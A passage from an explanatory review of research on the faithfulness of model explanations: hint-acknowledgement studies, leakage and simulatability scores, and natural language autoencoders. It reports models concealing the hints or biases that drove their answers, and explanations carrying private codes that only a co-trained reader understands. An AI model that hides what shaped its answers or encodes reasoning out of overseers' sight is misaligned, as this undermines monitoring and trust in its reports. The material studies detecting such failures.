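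On 30 questions about social bias, the overall scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with intervals that overlap widely. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. In one medical case, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less. The method relies on GPT-4o to edit the questions and read the explanations, and Matton and colleagues found occasional errors in GPT-4o's output. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated.

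### Biased prompts

Turpin and colleagues (2023) had models write an explanation before giving an answer. They biased the prompt, for instance by suggesting an answer or by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). If the bias changed the model's answer and the explanation didn't mention the bias, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the test with a simplified example in which a model has to work out 3! (3 × 2 × 1). Without a suggestion, it multiplies the numbers and answers 6. When the user suggests 3, it writes "3! = 3" and answers 3. The answer may well depend on the written step, so the explanation could be causally faithful, but it doesn't mention the suggestion that led the model to write that step.

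More recent models also leave out such influences. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave hints to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and measured how often the models acknowledged a hint that had influenced them. The study checked for acknowledgement in two ways, with an automatic text search and with Claude Sonnet as a judge.

| Type of hint | Acknowledged, by text search | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet |
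|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Claude Sonnet judged that the models acknowledged the hints in about 70% of all cases. Some models did so far less often for particular types of hint. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 16.7% of the consistency hints, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24.2% of the sycophancy hints.

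The choice of judge changes which hints models seem to acknowledge least. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, has the highest acknowledgement rate by text search but the second lowest by Claude Sonnet. This is probably because a search can count any mention of the user's opinion, even "the user suggests B, but I'll work it out myself". For metadata, the search found fewer acknowledgements than Claude Sonnet did, perhaps because it missed paraphrases.

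A text search may be enough when the hint is simple. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added hints such as "The correct answer is option B" to medical questions, and its text search agreed perfectly with people's judgements in spot checks. The study also separates the share of answers that match the hint from the share that differ from the model's answer without the hint. This matters because a model may choose the hinted option for other reasons.

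Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model can't be expected to mention a bias that it doesn't recognise, such as a pattern in the order of the answers. This is a good reason not to call the omission deceptive, but the explanation is still unfaithful because it gives the reader the wrong idea of what produced the answer.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests change the input and compare outputs without examining how the model computes either the label or the explanation. A model could learn to give matching labels and explanations through unrelated internal processes.

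Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input changes the label, the model's reasoning does depend on that input. One can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that looking inside a model isn't guaranteed to reveal its reasoning either. One method that searched a model's internal features for what it "knows" to be true often found unrelated features instead.

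Both sides seem partly right. An explanation that fails a test by omitting an influential word has left out part of what determined the label, except in the rare cases that Atanasova and colleagues describe. Passing is weaker evidence, because a test covers only the words or concepts that the researchers changed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) ties faithfulness more closely to behaviour by requiring an explanation to help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.

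Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't need edited inputs. It hides random sets of input tokens to estimate how much each token contributed to the label and to the explanation, then takes the cosine between the two lists of contributions. If three tokens contributed (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to the label and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to the explanation, the score would be 0.18/0.54 = 0.33. But similar contributions don't show that the explanation is correct. A model might rely on "not" for both the label and the explanation and still misstate what "not" did. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures only self-consistency.

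### Different tests, different verdicts

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For five of these tests, the table shows the percentage of e-SNLI explanations that passed. In all five, the explanation came before the label.

| Change | The explanation passes if | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a bias to the prompt | the answer stays the same or the explanation mentions the bias | 1% | 100% |
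| Cut the explanation short | the answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Insert a mistake into the explanation | the answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Replace the explanation with filler | the answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Reword the explanation | the answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2 rarely changes its answer, whatever the researchers edit, so it passes the tests that reward a stable answer and fails those that reward a change. The failures show that its answers didn't depend on its explanations. But the perfect scores aren't evidence that the explanations are good, and averaging the five results would make little sense.

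Tests still disagree in newer work. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two recent measures to explanations from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The measures gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations.

One measure averages three scores, including one for whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions about it. The other measure rewrites the explanation to support a different label and gives it to the model with the original question. If the model switches to that label, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that follows any text it receives would pass this test even if its original explanation did not describe the reason for its label.

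Some of the disagreement may also come from the cut-off. Dhaini and colleagues count the top quarter of explanations on the first measure as faithful. If three-quarters of all explanations counted as faithful on the second measure, the two results would differ for at least half of them, even if both measures ranked the explanations in the same order. Within each data set, the disagreement ran in the same direction for all models, which would be consistent with an effect of the cut-off. Comparing the first measure's raw scores with the second measure's verdicts would show how much disagreement remains without the cut-off.

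## Judging a sentence by what a reader can recover from it

One can also treat an explanation as a message and judge it by how well a reader without access to the classifier can recover information from it. The 2016 bird generator's reward worked this way, increasing when a second network could recover the species from the sentence. A reader might also try to recover the classifier's decisions on other inputs, or its internal features. Success at each of these tasks supports a different claim about faithfulness.

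### Recovering the decision

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a game between an explainer and a layperson. The explainer receives a text, the label that a classifier gave it and, in some versions, the classifier's internal features. It selects a few words from the text. The layperson, which can be a person or a small model, receives these words in no particular order and guesses the label. The communication success rate is the share of N texts for which the guess matches the classifier's label:

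CSR = (1/N) Σ_n [C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))]

Here C is the classifier, E is the explainer and L is the layperson. The square bracket is 1 if the layperson's label matches the classifier's and 0 if it doesn't. The layperson has to reproduce the classifier's label even when that label is wrong.

In most of the experiments, the layperson is a linear model with a weight for each word. Treviso and Martins kept it simple because a more powerful model might guess well even from bad explanations. They compared several ways of selecting words from the same classifier's input. The attention method takes the words the classifier weights most heavily when it combines them. The erasure method repeatedly finds the word with the most attention, blanks it out and runs the classifier again. The table gives success rates in percent, with ten words selected per text (four for SNLI).

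| Selection | IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp (reviews) | AG News (topics) | SNLI (sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.30 | 58.27 | 92.38 | 75.83 |
| Gradient | 86.30 | 70.54 | 96.49 | 76.74 |
| Erasure | 92.17 | 78.72 | 97.31 | 77.88 |
| Attention | 93.06 | 81.00 | 97.59 | 78.66 |

The success rate means little without the random baseline, because ten random words from a news story are usually enough to identify its topic. On SNLI, the layperson also receives one of the two sentences in full, and can match the classifier about 74% of the time from that sentence alone.

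The success rate rises at first as the explainer sends more words, then falls when the message gets too long. If the explainer sends the whole text, the layperson is just classifying it again, and the message contains no information about how the classifier made its decision.

Treviso and Martins also showed people the words selected from each of 200 IMDB and 200 SNLI texts, arranged as a shuffled cloud. With five words from each film review, people matched the classifier's decision 89.25% of the time when attention had selected the words and 73.50% when gradients had.

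These results show that the selected words indicate the label, but not that they influenced the classifier. Treviso and Martins themselves treat communication success as a criterion of plausibility.

### Words that give the label away

An explainer with access to the label can put it in the sentence. "It looks like a cardinal" lets any reader recover a bird classifier's decision but gives no reason for it. Banning species names wouldn't solve the problem, because an explainer and a reader trained together can end up using other words as a code for the species. A set of ten words from a dictionary of 1,000 can carry about 78 bits, far more than the 7.6 or so (log₂ 200) needed to specify one of 200 species.

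Treviso and Martins encountered this problem when they trained an explainer and a layperson together. They barred the explainer from sending very common words, added a loss term that made it predict the classifier's average internal features, and hid the classifier's label from it part of the time. The table shows the results on IMDB validation texts as the explainer received the label more often. Entropy measures the variety of the words the explainer sent.

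| How often the explainer receives the label | Communication success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.04% | 6.16 |
| 20% of the time | 98.52% | 6.05 |
| 50% of the time | 99.68% | 5.63 |
| Always | 99.92% | 3.72 |

If the entropy is in bits, 3.72 corresponds to about 13 equally common words, compared with about 670 for the attention method's 9.38. A vocabulary that small can't express the particular reasons for thousands of decisions. Treviso and Martins chose the 20% setting as a compromise.

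With that setting, people matched the classifier on 96.75% of the film reviews, more than with any other method. On SNLI, the trained layperson matched it on 93.50% of the same kind of messages, but people matched it on only 58.00%, their worst result with any method. Treviso and Martins conclude that this task needs more sophisticated explainers. The gap also suggests that the words had acquired a meaning for the trained layperson that they didn't have for people. Entropy didn't reveal this, because it was 9.81 on SNLI, slightly above the attention method's 9.76.

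In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg found that label leakage can occur even inside a classifier. They examined models in which a selector picks words from the text and a predictor assigns the label from those words alone. The selector can make the decision itself and pass it on through its choice of words, for example by selecting words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another. They call this a Trojan explanation. Researchers had considered the selected words in such models a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else.

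To test whether a model's decision could be recovered from cues a reader would ignore, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to guess the decision from only the positions of the selected words. For one model, the network was right 69.11% of the time on IMDB, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% of the time on AG News, where chance is 25%. In another test, a network received only counts of commas, capital letters and similar features. On IMDB, it guessed the decision correctly 57.83% of the time when the counts came from the selected words and 51.22% of the time when they came from the full text. The decision was therefore partly recoverable from such cues, although Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor used them.

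The selected words can mislead even without a code. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned from human explanations, in which people avoid giving such a reason. It decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but sends the predictor the word "disappointed". The predictor does use "disappointed", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest having the classifier decide first and then selecting words as evidence for its decision, so that the selector can't influence it.

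*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score for generated explanations that measures how much they help an observer predict a model's output, while controlling for how directly they reveal it. One way to control for this is to separate the explanations that reveal the label on their own from those that don't. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the label and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The overall gain is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 5 = 31 percentage points, even though the explanations were useful only when they revealed the label. Giving the two groups equal weight reduces the gain to (40 − 5)/2 = 17.5 points.

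Hase and colleagues also trained generators with a penalty for leakage, which can improve the adjusted score. But a good reason may also reveal the label. A reader who knows birds can recover "cardinal" from "a red bird with a crest and a black face", and a penalty on everything that reveals the label would discourage that sentence.

### Predicting decisions on other inputs

Leakage stops mattering if the observer already knows the label and has to predict something else. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested language models' explanations of their own answers this way. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model receives the question, the answer and a related question, perhaps about a patient of a different age. It predicts the first model's answer to the related question twice, once without the explanation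 and once with it.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalised gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations that make predictions worse get a negative score.

The choice of related questions matters a great deal. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for inserting random words, which can produce unnatural inputs, and for changing only one concept at a time, which can miss interactions. Questions that differ too much from the original cause another problem. If a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, an observer predicting how it will compare a pea with a dollar bill also needs to know the model's estimate of the bill's weight. Mayne and colleagues therefore drew related cases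 from existing data sets and allowed at most two features to differ.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven data sets on topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors, and the results are averages over the five. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Even the best explanations therefore left nearly two-thirds of the predictors' errors in place.

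Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Of the ten models in their table, Gemini 3 Flash gave such explanations in 5.8% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 7.7%, and Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, in 15.1%. In one dilemma, a car could continue into four men or swerve into four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

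That example resembles the omissions of gender and wealth that Matton and colleagues found, but social categories were not the main source of misleading explanations. On the income data, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, rather than hiding social bias.

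They also replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. A less demanding account is that a model tends to apply the same principles to similar questions, so the principles it states in an explanation also predict its other answers. Either way, the explanation contains information about this particular model, not only about what a sensible model would do.

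The same test would distinguish the two image classifiers, one of which relied on the colour of a beak and the other on its shape. Someone who reads "because the beak is orange" should predict that only changing the colour will lower the logit. The reader doesn't need to make this prediction to recover the original label from the sentence.

### Turning an internal state into text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead require the text to contain enough information to rebuild an internal state. Their system describes a language model's activations, the internal features the model computes as it processes a text, rather than explaining a classifier's decision.

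Let h be the activation at one layer for one token. A verbalizer, which is a copy of the language model, receives h in the place where it would normally receive a word's vector, and writes a text z. A reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer from which h came, receives only z and produces a vector R(z). Training minimises the average squared error:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, as the 2016 bird generator did, but its reward is a small reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

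FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average activation has an expected squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has one of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require z to be true or even readable. When training began with plain copies of the language model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both networks a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and described what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions.

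The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving too far from its initial way of writing. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose, so the readable English comes from the warm start and the penalty rather than from the reconstruction score.

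Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the explanations by shuffling their points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which they take as a sign that the verbalizer doesn't depend on the exact wording.

They also found that explanations made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which training didn't reduce. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens and confirming them with other methods.

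Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from editing explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This result provides evidence of influence on the model's output, which a good reconstruction score does not provide.

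### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld give an example of how a false explanation can pass the reconstruction test. Suppose an explanation has two clauses: that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough to rebuild the activation. If the second adds nothing, deleting it or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose would not change the score. If the second clause does change the reconstruction, the score depends on whether it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, not on whether the clause is true.

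In an early result, explanations from a similar system that Chalnev developed independently picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers also outperformed the system at sorting the same activations into categories. Choosing one of 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits, which a single word from a 1,000-word dictionary could supply. Most of an explanation of several hundred tokens could therefore be wrong without affecting such a test.

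Šekrst and Geld also question the evidence from deleted claims. All the claims in that test were about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims that describe what the state does. Deleting a false claim related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstructor responded to closeness in meaning rather than truth.

They accept that the editing experiments show influence, but they point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. The steering results also fit more than one description of the state. In another experiment, a prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steering with the difference between the two versions made Claude Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers. The state was evidently connected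 to the choice, but it could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

This objection seems right, and it also applies to explanations of classifiers, which can compute a feature without using it.

### False claims and private codes

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests individual claims in explanations from a published natural language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available language model. The test replaces one claim with a false alternative and measures how much the reconstruction score falls. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the claim counts as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

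The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a lower threshold and 1.6% at a higher one. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general topic rather than on particular facts.

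Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control experiment, a related method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test had the same miss rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%, which is still small. Many of the facts also seem not to have been in the activations. After correction for chance, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) recovered about 6% of specific facts, compared with 18% for the general topic.

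A private code is a different failure, in which the text expresses the activation's information in misleading words. Suppose an activation is +1 if a seller is honest and −1 if not. The verbalizer could write "the seller has a blue cart" for +1 and "the seller has a green cart" for −1, and the reconstructor could learn to map these back to +1 and −1. The reconstruction would be perfect even if no seller had a cart. A reconstructor that was not trained with this verbalizer would not have learned the code and might output 0 each time.

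Dingeto looked for such codes in two artificial worlds, a story and a marketplace, where the true value of every detail was known. Private codes developed in all five runs of standard training. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one, the share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

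This doesn't necessarily contradict Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding of little hidden coding, because Dingeto's artificial worlds are much simpler than the texts in that study. But the study's tests would also miss a code like the blue cart, since a French translation would still mention a blue cart. Testing the text on an independent reader is a better check, and the same comparison revealed the gap between people and the trained layperson on SNLI.

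Dingeto's solution is to train the language model itself so that a simple probe can read selected facts from its activations. In the artificial worlds, new verbalizers stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they stated the facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. The method also changes the model it is supposed to explain, and it covers only facts chosen in advance. Dingeto says that "faithful" here means that a claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, not that it describes how the model later uses the activation.

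### Testing the text against behaviour

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests explanations more directly against what the model does. In one test, Qwen3-8B receives 31 multiple-choice questions. A symbol marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model gets the last question wrong, removing the symbol shows whether it had influenced the answer. A judge then has to determine whether the symbol had this influence from the explanation of one activation.

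Scores on this test improved during only the first 100 of 500 training steps. Changes to the method, such as giving the verbalizer activations from several layers, didn't affect them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would do under other conditions. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which these systems were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

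The explanations did better at revealing information about the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 wordings of the request. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate from explanations of its activations than from the text itself. This advantage may hold only for weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

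Better reconstruction didn't always make explanations more useful. Averaged over 12 runs, scores for identifying a book's period, and for naming a method the model might have used on a maths problem, rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. A further test measured whether explanations showed that the model had detected its own fabrication, but the results varied too much between runs to compare versions of the explanation method.

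Bazzani and Mossing also trained the verbalizer for another 50 steps with a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones. This made its claims substantially more accurate, but longer training made the explanations vague. The penalty also risks discouraging claims that are false of the text but true of the model. Because such claims are possible, the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling an implausible explanation false. An explanation that says a baking recipe is about dogs is probably wrong, but one can't rule out that it describes the model's computation. Similarly, "red beak" was false of the bird with the red fruit but might have described the classifier's mistake.

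Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen attributes this problem partly to the reconstructor having to return a single activation. Suppose one explanation fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally well. The best single guess for either explanation is (0, 0), with a squared error of 1, so both get the same reward despite their different content. Chen's method instead models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. On three families of language models, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

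### What each kind of recovery supports

The two bronzed cowbird classifiers from the discussion of the 2016 generator show how these tests differ. One relies on the red eye and the other on the black plumage, so "Because it has a red eye" is true only of the first.

| Target | Classifier that relies on the eye | Classifier that relies on the plumage |
|---|---|---|
| Label | bronzed cowbird | bronzed cowbird |
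| Internal features | red eye and black plumage | red eye and black plumage |
| Effect of painting the eye brown | the logit falls | the logit stays the same |

Recovering the label from a sentence can't distinguish the classifiers. If the readers are people, it supports the claim that the words indicate the species, which is a form of plausibility. Recovering the internal features can't distinguish the classifiers either, even if the reconstruction is perfect, because they have identical features. Recovering them does support the claim that the classifier's features contain the information in the text, provided that the text's individual claims are grounded and an independent reader can use them.

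Only the prediction about the painted eye distinguishes the two classifiers, so only this kind of recovery supports the claim that the eye influenced the decision. Its value still depends on the choice of inputs. If the related photographs show only black birds with red eyes and brown birds with brown eyes, a reader who believes the sentence will predict both classifiers equally well. Real photographs, like the real cases Mayne and colleagues used, avoid unnatural inputs but preserve such correlations. The test needs some birds whose eyes and plumage don't match in the usual way, and somebody has to suspect that the classifier relies on plumage before looking for them.
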